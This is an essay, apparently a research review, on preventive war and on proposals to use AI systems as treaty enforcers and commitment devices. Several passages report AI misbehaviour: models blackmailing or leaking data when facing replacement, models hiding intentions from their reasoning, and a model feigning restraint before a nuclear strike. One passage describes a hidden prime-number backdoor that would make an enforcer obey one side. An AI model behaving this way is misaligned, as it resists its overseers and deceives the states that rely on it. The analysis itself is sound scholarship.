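When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, although Moscow kept the ability to launch them. Ukraine agreed to give them up. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack it. They also promised to seek action from the UN Security Council if another state attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if anyone questioned whether they were keeping their promises. None of them promised to defend Ukraine, which is why American negotiators chose the word "assurances" over "guarantees".

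Russia, one of the three powers that had given the assurances, seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. It could veto any action by the Security Council. The other two powers had the conventional strength to hurt Russia but did not want to risk a nuclear war. They sent Ukraine weapons and money and imposed sanctions on Russia, which was more than the memorandum required, but they did not send troops to fight.

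Detection was a smaller problem. In 2014 Russia at first denied that the unmarked soldiers in Crimea were its own, and a trusted monitor might have exposed this sooner. But in the weeks before the 2022 invasion, the American and British governments publicly warned of it. Better information might have persuaded more of Ukraine's allies to prepare, but it would not have made anyone willing to fight a nuclear power.

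The Budapest Memorandum is weak evidence about what a true guarantee can do, because it never offered one. The warheads Ukraine gave up were also not yet a usable deterrent. Ukraine would have needed time and money to gain control of them and maintain them, and both Russia and the United States would have opposed the effort. Still, Ukrainian leaders have concluded that a promise to consult is not worth giving up weapons for.

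Much of the argument in the negotiations of 2025 and early 2026 was about how to avoid a repetition. American officials spoke of a guarantee like Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but President Trump ruled out sending American ground troops. In September 2025 President Macron of France said that 26 countries were ready to contribute to a force that would protect Ukraine after a ceasefire, and in January 2026 Britain and France signed a declaration of intent to send troops. Russia rejected any force from NATO countries.

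These proposals were meant to show that the guarantors were willing to fight by putting their soldiers at risk, as Britain had done in Zimbabwe. But Russia has far more soldiers than Rhodesia had, and it has nuclear weapons. To be deterred, Russia would have to believe that France and Britain would fight if it killed their troops, and perhaps that the United States would help them.

The length of the guarantee was also in dispute. In December 2025 President Zelensky said that the United States had offered a 15-year guarantee and that he had asked for up to 50 years. In the earlier example of a ten-year guarantee, the declining state D still preferred to fight at the start if it discounted the future by less than about 3.4% a year. That threshold falls to about 2.3% with a 15-year guarantee and about 0.7% with a 50-year one.

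Russia and Ukraine disagreed about what would make a guarantor impartial. The draft treaty they discussed in spring 2022 would have made Russia one of Ukraine's guarantors, and Russia wanted the guarantors to act only if all of them agreed. Ukraine could not accept a guarantee that Russia, the most likely attacker, could block. Russia did not regard a force from NATO countries as neutral. A machine that neither side controlled would meet Russia's stated objection, but it would not satisfy Russia if Russia really wanted to be able to use force later.

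A machine might provide persistence and impartiality here, and it could provide will in the narrow sense that it would not be afraid. Capability would be the hardest to provide. To punish Russia, the machine would need weapons that could survive a Russian nuclear attack, or control over trade and money that Russia could not do without. If those weapons belonged to NATO countries, Russia could threaten to retaliate against their cities, and it would know that their citizens would want the power to call the machine off.

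### Japan in 1941

A guarantee can prevent only those wars that would be caused at least partly by fear of a broken promise. Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 is one of the best cases for the theory of preventive war, because Japanese leaders talked openly about their country's decline. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. When it moved troops into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off oil exports to Japan. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States and had enough in stock for roughly two years.

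The Japanese navy also expected to fall from about 70% of the American navy's strength in 1941 to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. The navy's chief of staff argued that if war was coming, Japan should fight while it still had the fuel.

Powell's condition can be used to test roughly whether this was enough to cause a war. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two navies, Japan's chance would have fallen from 41% in 1941 to 23% in 1944, with a largest one-year drop of about 10 percentage points. A drop of that size causes war only if the war would destroy less than about 9% of what is at stake, and the war that followed was far more destructive. The loss of oil strengthens the case that the shift caused the war, since a navy without fuel has almost no chance of winning. If Japan's chance had dropped from 41% to zero at once, war would have followed as long as it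 destroyed less than about 29% of what was at stake.

On these figures, decline explains why Japan attacked in 1941 and not later, but it explains the choice of war only if Japanese leaders also expected a limited war. Many did hope that early victories would lead the Americans to negotiate. They seriously misjudged American resolve, and an enforcer of promises would not have corrected that mistake.

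The two sides also wanted incompatible things. The United States demanded that Japan withdraw from China, and the Japanese army refused to give up what it had fought for. General Tojo, the war minister, warned in October that yielding would endanger Japan's hold on Manchuria and Korea as well. His warning partly reflected a fear of later demands, which an enforcer could have eased by guaranteeing Japan's oil supplies and a limit on its concessions. But an enforcer that protected existing borders would have opposed Japan in China in 1937, and China would not have accepted one that let Japan keep its conquests. Japan's leaders might have rejected even a perfect guarantee because it offered them too little.

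### Iraq and Iran

In Coe's account, the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 because containment had become too burdensome and it could not trust Iraq's promises about nuclear weapons. UN inspectors were in Iraq in the final months before the war, so that period is a test of how much the distrust mattered. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Iraq had not revived it, but the United States invaded less than two weeks later.

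American leaders may not have believed the report, because inspectors had missed much of Iraq's nuclear work before 1991. If so, a more reliable monitor could have mattered a great deal. They may have believed that Iraq had no active programme but expected it to start one when sanctions ended, in which case they needed a lasting guarantee more than a better report. Or they may have wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein for other reasons, such as remaking the region's politics or showing American resolve after the 11 September 2001 attacks. A guarantee about nuclear weapons would not have achieved those aims. All three motives probably coexisted within the government, and people who agree on the documents still disagree about which was decisive.

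The war on Iran that the United States and Israel began in 2026 raises the same questions, but both sides had a longer record of broken commitments. Iran hid nuclear sites from inspectors for years. In 2015 it accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief, and inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement, which his predecessor had signed, and restored the sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the level used in weapons.

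The agreement's monitoring worked, but the agreement did not last. An enforcer would have had to hold Iran to its limits and also keep the United States from reimposing sanctions while Iran complied. Supporters of the withdrawal would object that the agreement was bad because some of its limits expired and it did not cover missiles. That is a dispute about terms, and Fearon expected better enforcement to make such disputes worse.

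When Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Iran then restricted inspections, and the International Atomic Energy Agency could no longer verify where the material was. The attacks damaged Iran's ability to build a weapon but also destroyed much of the information needed for a new agreement. Preventive action can therefore create uncertainty that makes another war look necessary.

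On a preventive account of the 2026 war, the attackers expected Iran to rebuild and eventually acquire a nuclear weapon, and could not rely on any promise that it would stop. The main difficulty with this account is that Iran was unusually weak. Israel had badly damaged its air defences and its Lebanese ally, Hezbollah, in 2024. A weak state can still be a rising one if its rivals expect it to recover, so the attackers' advantage fits the theory. But it fits equally well with a simpler account, in which they saw an easy opportunity to destroy an enemy's forces or bring down its government.

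How an enforcer could have prevented the war depends on which account is right. If the attackers feared a future Iranian bomb, a trusted system that could find and stop secret enrichment would have removed much of their reason to fight. If they wanted a different government in Tehran, the enforcer could have prevented the war only by threatening to punish the United States and Israel. For Japan's attack in 1941, historians can test the preventive account against records of what Japanese leaders told one another. Most of the equivalent records for 2026 are still secret. Public justifications are a poor substitute, because a government has an incentive to describe the danger as urgent whatever its reason for attacking.

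## AI systems as commitment devices

Human guarantees often failed because a government could change its mind. Egypt told the peacekeepers to leave, the Security Council cut its force in Rwanda, and President Trump withdrew from the agreement with Iran. A commitment device is anything that makes such a reversal impossible or very damaging to whoever attempts it. Several writers propose using AI systems as commitment devices.

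The proposals differ in what they would bind. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) would bind the AI agents that carry out a government's orders. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how a powerful state could bind itself, partly by limiting its own AI systems and weapons. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden et al., 2023) describes an AI-run institution with its own military force, much like the enforcer in *Freeing Thucydides*.

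| | Treaty-following agents | Self-restraint | Separate enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it binds | The agents that work for each government | The strongest state | Every state in the agreement |
| What happens if a government orders a breach | The agents refuse | The state's own systems refuse, or the state loses assets | The enforcer stops or punishes the breach |
| Who could undo it | The government that runs the agents | The state that restrained itself | Possibly nobody |

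### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

An AI agent can pursue a goal through many steps without further instructions. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect governments to use agents for intelligence, logistics and military work. They propose agents that obey their government unless an order would breach a particular treaty. Before each action, an agent would look for relevant provisions, compare plausible readings of them, and consult the rulings of any arbitrator the treaty names. It would then estimate the chance that the action would breach the treaty, and refuse if that chance was too high.

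This would address a commitment problem that AI itself could create. Maas and Olasunkanmi call AI agents "henchmen" if they are loyal to a government but indifferent to the law. A henchman might break a treaty without orders because it judged that the breach would help its government. Rivals could not tell whether the government had ordered the breach, so even a government that meant to keep its word would struggle to prove its intent. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, but henchmen would have no conscience or career to protect. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

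Treaty-following agents could also help a rising state keep its promises. In the earlier example, R grows from 1 unit of force to 4 while D stays at 1. R will keep to an equal split only if its chance of winning a war is 0.625 or less, so it must be unable to attack with more than about 1.67 units. If treaty-following agents controlled 58% of R's forces and refused to join an attack, R would gain nothing by attacking, and no outside army would be needed to restrain it. But R's human soldiers and older weapons would still obey, and R might replace the agents before it attacked.

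D would therefore have to check that R's agents were following the treaty, that R had not altered them since the last inspection, and that R could not give forbidden work to agents the treaty did not cover. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect these checks to be less intrusive than monitoring everything a government does. But the agents would hold military plans, so inspecting the agents closely could reveal the secrets that made inspections dangerous in Coe and Vaynman's account.

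D would also need to know how R's agents interpret the treaty. Training can push language models towards answers that please their users, so R's agents might favour readings that suit R. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that negotiators could test the agents on many cases until both sides accept the results. But an agent might behave differently outside the tests, and R could keep repeating an order until the agent obeyed. If an agent refuses a forbidden order 97% of the time and each attempt is independent, it has a 46% chance of obeying at least once in 20 attempts.

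The proposal does not specify when a state could withdraw from the treaty. If R could withdraw once it had grown strong, its agents would stop refusing just when D most needed them to.

### A strong state that restrains itself

Patell and Guest argue that a rival might start a preventive war if it feared that the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI, though they are not sure such an advantage is possible. Rivals may feel threatened even though private companies build the technology. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power.

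The United States could promise not to threaten other countries' survival, but the promise would have to hold after American power had grown enormously and new leaders had taken office. In Patell and Guest's model, a government is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. Suppose that using its advantage in power would be worth 10 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and that a preventive war would leave either type 5 worse off. If the government spends 4 beforehand to show goodwill, its rival learns nothing, because an aggressive government would also spend 4 to avoid the war and gain 10 later. A penalty of 4 for using the advantage doesn't work either, because an aggressive government would still gain 6, so the penalty has to be at least 10.

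Damage to a country's reputation is probably too small a penalty, since a dominant state may no longer need other states' goodwill. Patell and Guest therefore consider more drastic measures. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. But AI might make the United States so rich that losing the chips would matter little, or so powerful that it could capture them during the attack.

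A mechanism could instead disable American data centres or weapons automatically when it detected a first strike. The 2015 agreement with Iran included a legal version. If a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Weapons could also have built-in limits that let them fire only after an enemy attack, or that disable them when they cross a border. A limit based on location is simpler, because it is easier to determine where a missile is than who started a war. With any of these mechanisms, each side would have a reason to propose a trigger that it secretly knew how to fool.

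The United States could also build AI systems that were unable or unwilling to help with an attack. Rivals would have to check every system they knew about and confirm there were no secret ones, which might mean tracking large amounts of the country's computing power. Each system would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest warn that limits this durable could preserve mistakes as well as good principles. Ordinary scientific research could also produce new weapons, even if the AI systems never helped to use them.

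They are more hopeful about cases where the rival is uncertain. Suppose D can get 0.4 a year by fighting now, or 0.5 a year in peace unless R gains a decisive advantage and uses it, which would leave D with nothing. If D sees a 50% chance that R will gain the advantage and a 50% chance that R would then use it, peace is worth 0.375 to D, so it fights. If modest safeguards lower the chance that R would use the advantage to just under 40%, D will keep the peace. Self-restraint may avert a preventive war even if it isn't foolproof. It would do less to end an arms race, because it leaves the strong state free to keep building.

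### An institution with its own force

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could keep an institution working toward its original goals for millions of years. Rivals could design AI systems around a compromise and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. Such an institution could protect a declining state from a rising one and punish whichever side struck first. A change of government would not release a country from its promises.

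To prevent the institution's goals from drifting, its designers could store copies of the original system in many places and regularly reset working systems to a tested state. In a difficult case, the institution could start several copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and compare their judgements. If five copies each make an independent mistake in 5% of cases, a majority vote will be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. But if all five share a flaw, they will make the same mistakes and the vote will not help. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) warns of such shared failures because many AI agents may be based on a few similar models.

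Rivals would have to be sure that the institution did not secretly favour one of them. They could test it in simulated crises and examine its internal computations. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a system might still behave well except when it received an input that its testers could not produce. For example, an engineer loyal to R could multiply two very large prime numbers and build only the product into the system. The system would obey R when it received the two primes, which nobody else could work out from the product. No amount of ordinary testing would reveal this trigger, so D's inspectors would have to understand the system's internal workings to find it.

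An institution can also be too stable. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution determined to avoid drift could respond to confusing cases with a poor but safe option, or even halt technological progress. An enforcer that did this would tend to favour states that benefit from the status quo. Their argument is about what would be feasible with enough time and effort. They assume that developers have learned to give AI systems the intended goals and that the institution already has unchallenged military and economic power. The argument therefore doesn't explain how rivals could safely hand over that power.

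### How commitments can cause conflict

The ability to make binding commitments can also create a new reason to fight. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, each is equally likely to win a war, and fighting would destroy 0.8 of the prize. War is worth only 0.1 to each, so an equal split would be much better for both. But suppose A can install a machine that will start a war unless A receives 0.85. If B sees this before making its own commitment, B will accept 0.15, because fighting would give it only 0.1. B could do the same to A by committing first.

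| | B commits to demanding 0.85 | B does not commit |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits to demanding 0.85** | War: 0.1 each | A gets 0.85, B gets 0.15 |
| **A does not commit** | A gets 0.15, B gets 0.85 | 0.5 each |

Both sides therefore have a reason to hurry. If they must decide without seeing each other's choice, and both follow the same strategy, each commits with probability 87.5% in equilibrium. They fight about 77% of the time, and each expects a payoff of only 0.19, compared with the 0.5 each could have had without the machines.

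The danger is greater when war is more destructive. If war destroyed only 0.2 of the prize, B could get 0.4 by fighting, so A could not demand more than 0.6. Very destructive wars discourage a declining state from attacking in Powell's model, but here they increase what a state can gain by committing first.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how AI systems might avoid this trap by making commitments conditional. A's machine could offer an equal split but fight any opponent that insisted on more. B would then gain nothing by committing to 0.85, provided it knew about A's machine in time. But the two sides may disagree about what is reasonable. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, one side locks in a demand for 50% and the other a demand for 70%, so no division can satisfy both. DiGiovanni also explains that a side might deliberately avoid learning about its opponent's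 commitments, because the opponent has less reason to commit early if doing so can't influence anyone. If both sides do this, each may commit without knowing what the other has done.

DiGiovanni's model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. Better enforcement and better measurement of military strength would therefore not be enough to remove this danger. An enforcer could refuse to enforce extreme demands, but it would have to be in place before the states made them.

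Hammond and colleagues warn that commitment can also make extortion credible. Suppose A can destroy a port worth 0.3 to B, at a cost of 0.1 to itself. B might ignore a threat from A's government, which would gain nothing by carrying it out. But if A has a machine that will attack unless B pays 0.2, B is better off paying. B could protect itself by announcing first that its own machine will never pay. But if each installs its machine without knowing about the other's, A's machine attacks, B loses the port and A loses 0.1. Hammond and colleagues note that some commitments may be credible only if humans cannot intervene, which would leave nobody able to stop the attack.

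Patell and Guest raise the related concern that rivals might use threats to force the United States to make unreasonable commitments. Such threats are less useful against a government that has no way to bind its AI systems.

One response is to limit the damage when commitments clash. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes research by Oesterheld and Conitzer on "safe Pareto improvements", which restrict commitments in ways guaranteed not to harm any party. In a simpler version, A and B would agree that incompatible demands lead to a limited contest worth 0.3 to each instead of a war worth 0.1. In the game above, both would then always commit, because a clash would be better than accepting 0.15. Each would get 0.3, which is more than 0.19 but less than 0.5. Such an agreement isn't guaranteed to help in other cases, because making clashes less harmful can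 encourage both sides to demand more.

### Experiments on binding agreements between AI agents

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, studied agents that learned by trial and error. In each turn, every agent proposed its own next action, saw the other proposals, and decided whether to commit to the joint plan. If all committed, the software carried out the plan. Otherwise, they acted freely. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it. Without a joint commitment, they learned to cheat.

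Another of their games shows why the length of a commitment matters. In any turn, one agent could gain 2 if the other accepted a loss of 1. One-turn commitments were useless because the agent that sacrificed first had no guarantee that the other would do the same in return. When agents could commit to several turns at once, they learned to alternate, so each gained 1 over every two turns. A declining state likewise needs a promise that covers later periods.

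Zhu and colleagues also tested a public goods game with 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents, and the agents agreed to joint plans more than 99% of the time at every group size. But this version of the training steered agents towards fair offers by discouraging proposals that would leave any agent worse off, and governments would not be steered in this way.

Language models also respond well to binding agreements. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games where each player is tempted to act selfishly. In the basic games, all the models consistently acted selfishly. *CoopEval* then added repeated play, information about players' past conduct, contracts, or a third party that could act for the players. Contracts and the third party were most effective at getting the models to cooperate. Repeated play was much less effective when the models kept changing partners.

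One of the games was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose a contract makes any player who cheats pay the other 2. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does, because it always gives 2 and cheating always gives 1. If both cheat, the two payments cancel out and each player still gets 1.

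The third party in these games, which Tewolde and colleagues call a mediator, moved on behalf of players who delegated their decision to it. It could promise to cooperate if both players delegated and to cheat if only one did, so a player risked nothing by delegating. The players knew its full plan in advance. In Zhu and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a third party that had to learn its strategy during training did worse than voluntary commitments, and one version never settled on a consistent outcome. This suggests that an enforcer should have a fixed public rule, though the two experiments also differed in many other ways.

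Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation increased in a simulated population where more successful models became more common. The models usually justified their choices at least partly by self-interest, so this cooperation did not depend on goodwill. Without binding agreements, cooperation may depend more on the model. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which cooperation among Claude models stayed at around 80–90% over successive generations, while among GPT-4 models it started at around 70% and declined.

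These experiments show that AI agents can recognise when a reliable agreement makes cooperation worthwhile. As in Quek's experiment, the software enforced the agreements perfectly, so the results provide no evidence that an AI system could enforce them.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how language models behave when nothing forces them to keep their word. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced.

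The models' actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time, but only 50% of the time for Gemini. Claude's matched 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but once a crisis had escalated, Claude went further than it had announced in 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones. In one game, GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear attack. Rivals should therefore be cautious about trusting a machine with their security just because it has behaved well in minor disputes.

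No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in between 64% and 86% of its games. Payne also found that conflicts escalated faster when both sides were highly credible. Credibility did not make the models safer, because they could use it to make threats as well as promises.

The simulation also included random accidents that replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the affected player knew. Accidents caused two of the three cases in which a model launched an all-out nuclear war, although GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme actions in both. An enforcer that judged states only by their actions would have treated these accidents as deliberate attacks.

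Payne's models played national leaders in severe crises and could not sign a binding treaty. The results show how badly some AI agents can behave without an enforcer, but not whether an enforcer would have restrained them. Researchers could test this by repeating the games with enforceable agreements and making the enforcer fail in some runs.

### The reliability of current systems

Current AI systems are far less predictable than these designs require. In February 2026 Patell and Guest wrote that no one had yet solved the problem of making AI systems reliably refuse certain requests, and that users had often got systems to do things their developers wanted to prevent. In tests that Maas and Olasunkanmi describe, leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement or a change of goals, often despite direct orders not to. Inspectors could not rely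 on a model's written reasoning to reveal such plans, because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. When researchers penalised models for stating bad intentions in their reasoning, the models learned to hide them. Maas and Olasunkanmi judged in 2025 that AI agents were probably still too brittle and unreliable to follow treaties as they propose. More capable agents might make fewer mistakes but be harder to supervise, since an agent skilled at legal argument could justify a breach so well that human lawyers would miss the flaw.

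## Evidence on what governments and publics accept

Even a machine without these weaknesses would work only if governments agreed in advance to accept its verdicts, including those against themselves. No government has faced that choice, so the closest evidence comes from how states have treated international courts and from surveys about automated weapons.

### Advance consent to a court

The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, hears disputes between states only with their consent. A state can consent to a single case or to disputes under a particular treaty. It can also accept the Court's "compulsory jurisdiction", which means agreeing in advance to let the Court hear legal disputes with any other state that has done the same. Accepting the Court's jurisdiction is weaker than accepting an enforcer, because the Court has no forces of its own and any permanent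 member of the Security Council can veto enforcement of its judgments.

Most states have still not accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Iceland became the 75th state to accept it in February 2026, bringing the total to 39% of UN members (Karsu, 2026, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*). Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. Russia and the People's Republic of China have never accepted it. France withdrew in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. The United States withdrew in the 1980s, after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for rebels there.

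Many of the states that accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice have excluded the cases they fear most. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, counted 74 declarations before Iceland's, 58 of them with at least one substantive reservation. In May 1994 Canada excluded disputes over its policing of certain Atlantic fisheries, two days before a law extending that policing beyond its own waters came into force. The following March it seized a Spanish trawler on the high seas. Spain sued, and the Court ruled that the reservation prevented it from hearing the case.

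Canada went further in 2023, after Iran accepted the Court's jurisdiction over a narrow class of disputes and sued Canada the next day. Two months later, Canada announced that any state wishing to sue it must give six months' written notice. Canada can also change or end its acceptance immediately, so it can now escape a case after learning that one is coming. Britain and Latvia had already adopted similar terms, and Penny thinks Britain's acceptance probably has no real compulsory effect either. If so, no permanent member of the Security Council has bound itself to the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. An enforcer on these terms would be useless to a declining state, because the rising state could leave just before attacking.

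States submit to the Court in individual cases and under particular treaties, but they are reluctant to accept outside judgment before they know what the dispute will be. When Canada first excluded some fishing and pollution disputes in 1970, Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau said it would not litigate vital issues where the law was inadequate or did not exist. An arms treaty with precise limits would partly meet that objection, but new weapons would keep raising questions that the treaty had not settled.

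### The trade court that one member closed

The members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accepted a much stronger system in 1995. Under the earlier trade agreement, the losing state could block a ruling. Under the new rules, a ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. The winner could impose trade penalties if the loser did not comply. A seven-member Appellate Body heard appeals.

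The United States refused to approve new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body until it had too few members to hear appeals. *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (EEAS, 2026) notes that the WTO has not guaranteed a binding outcome since 11 December 2019. A state that loses the first stage of a case can now appeal to the empty body, which leaves the ruling unresolved. The United States did this in February 2026, in a case about its clean-energy tax credits, as Kanth reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026). In November, Colombia proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members, about four-fifths of the total. The United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

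The United States objects mainly to how the WTO's judges interpreted the rules. It has listed 56 occasions between 2000 and 2019 on which, in its view, the Appellate Body created rights or obligations that members had never agreed to. In *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the US Trade Representative's office defended limits on the judges as a way to keep the country from being bound by rules that Congress had not approved. A machine enforcer would invite the same complaint. If it decided that a new type of drone counted as a missile, the state that owned the drones could argue that the machine had invented a rule.

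The United States may also want to impose tariffs without interference. At the November meeting it opposed Brazil's request for a ruling on two new American duties on Brazilian goods, of 25% and 12.5%. It had been slow to comply with rulings even while the Appellate Body was working. In April 2026 the US Trade Representative's office was still promising to consult Congress about parts of a steel ruling from 2001. A machine that interpreted the rules strictly would answer the principled objection, but it would not satisfy a government that wanted to keep its freedom of action.

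Other members have created a substitute for the Appellate Body among themselves. Barbados was the 60th WTO member to join it, according to Nation News' *Barbados joins temporary mechanism designed to resolve trade disputes*. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists China, the European Union, Japan and Britain among the participants, but not the United States. China's participation shows that a great power that rejects the International Court's compulsory jurisdiction will accept binding judgment on trade, where losing a case does not threaten its survival. The substitute is useful even without the United States, but an arms enforcer would do little for one of two rivals if the other refused to join.

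### Whether strict enforcement keeps states out

States keep most of the treaties they sign, although few treaties have strong enforcement, and some scholars have concluded from this that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that states choose which treaties to sign. States that expect weak enforcement may promise only what they would have done anyway.

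Downs and colleagues found support for this in arms control. SALT I, the 1972 agreement on long-range nuclear missiles, froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States had none under construction. Its successor, SALT II, would have let nuclear arsenals grow by 50–70%. The naval treaty that the great powers negotiated in Washington after the First World War required much more, and all its parties broke it. Two American aircraft carriers, for example, each weighed nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000.

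In a model by Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each can gain for a time by cheating on an agreement to cut them. A 5% cut lasts if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. If retaliation never ends, the largest cut that lasts is about 37%. A stronger enforcer should therefore let states make more ambitious agreements. Downs and colleagues cited the then-new WTO as an example, because they doubted that its members would have accepted such demanding trade rules without stricter enforcement. The later closure of the WTO's Appellate Body shows that a state may accept strict enforcement and then turn against it.

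Strict enforcement could also discourage states from joining if they fear breaking the rules by accident. Suppose a treaty is worth 0.1 a year to a state, but each year there is a 10% chance that the enforcer will punish it because of an error or an event it could not control. The state will join only if the penalty is below 1. If a deliberate cheat would gain 0.6 and has a 50% chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed 1.2, so no penalty would both deter cheating and persuade this state to join. If the enforcer caught 90% of cheats, a penalty of about 0.7 would do both. An accurate machine could therefore be more acceptable than a less accurate one because it could deter cheating with a smaller penalty.

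Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2015), in *How The Prospect of Non-Compliance Affects Elite Preferences for International Cooperation*, tested whether the fear of punishment keeps governments out of agreements. They surveyed 95 people with an average of 22 years' experience in fields close to American trade policy, including former members of Congress, senior officials and business executives. Each read about a proposed trade agreement. A random half read a version in which an independent body would promptly punish violations by taking away some of the treaty's benefits, while the rest read one with no formal punishment. Participants rated how likely they were to sign, then answered again after being told there was a 50% chance their country would be unable to comply.

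The share of participants who were more than 60% likely to sign fell from 64% to 37%. The possibility of formal punishment deepened the average fall by only about 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Hafner-Burton and colleagues conclude that experienced policymakers dislike making promises their country may break, even when nobody can formally punish a breach. The most patient participants were the most cautious, which suggests they worried about reputation or later retaliation.

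This is some evidence against the idea that penalties scare governments away, but not strong evidence. With only 95 participants, the results are consistent with an extra fall of up to about 12 points, and the penalty was mild compared with military force. Before the survey, Hafner-Burton and colleagues showed several trade decision-makers a version with automatic enforcement. The decision-makers found it implausible in any foreseeable system of trade law, so the researchers left it out. A machine enforcer would depend on automatic enforcement, though finding it implausible doesn't mean the decision-makers opposed it.

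### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have been more cautious about machines that use force. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use their nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep this control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report in *Delegating Destruction* that Russia had made no such pledge by January 2026. The pledges are political statements that no outside body inspects or enforces, so a later government could abandon them.

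They would not rule out a machine enforcer that counted warheads or used conventional weapons, since it could leave nuclear decisions to people. But a machine that threatened nuclear retaliation on its own authority would contradict them. It would also go further than the Soviet Union's Dead Hand, a system designed to detect a nuclear attack through radiation, seismic and pressure sensors. If Dead Hand lost contact with the leadership after an attack, it was to pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker, who still had to make the final decision.

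Schwartz and Horowitz studied whether automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing. They asked members of the British public and of Parliament to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Putin kept control of the launch in one version, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically when it detected a NATO attack. British and American intelligence agencies confirmed the threat in both versions.

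| Participants | Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy the threat | Expected risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points higher with automation | Lower with automation: 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 11% | 13 points higher with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher with automation | No clear difference | Higher with automation |
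| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | About 39% in both versions | 9 points lower with automation | No clear difference |

The public thought a machine was more likely than Putin to carry out the threat, so they saw automation as a commitment device. This result held in 2024 even after Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. Members of Parliament thought the two threats were equally credible but were less willing to defy the automated one. They may have been less sure of their judgment when a machine was involved, or have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

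These results only partly support the case for a machine enforcer. They suggest that a machine's threats might deter people, but nobody asked the participants whether they would agree to live under such a machine. The machine also belonged to an aggressor, so impartiality was not tested, and intelligence agencies had already confirmed that it was switched on. A real enforcer would itself have to convince governments that it was switched on.

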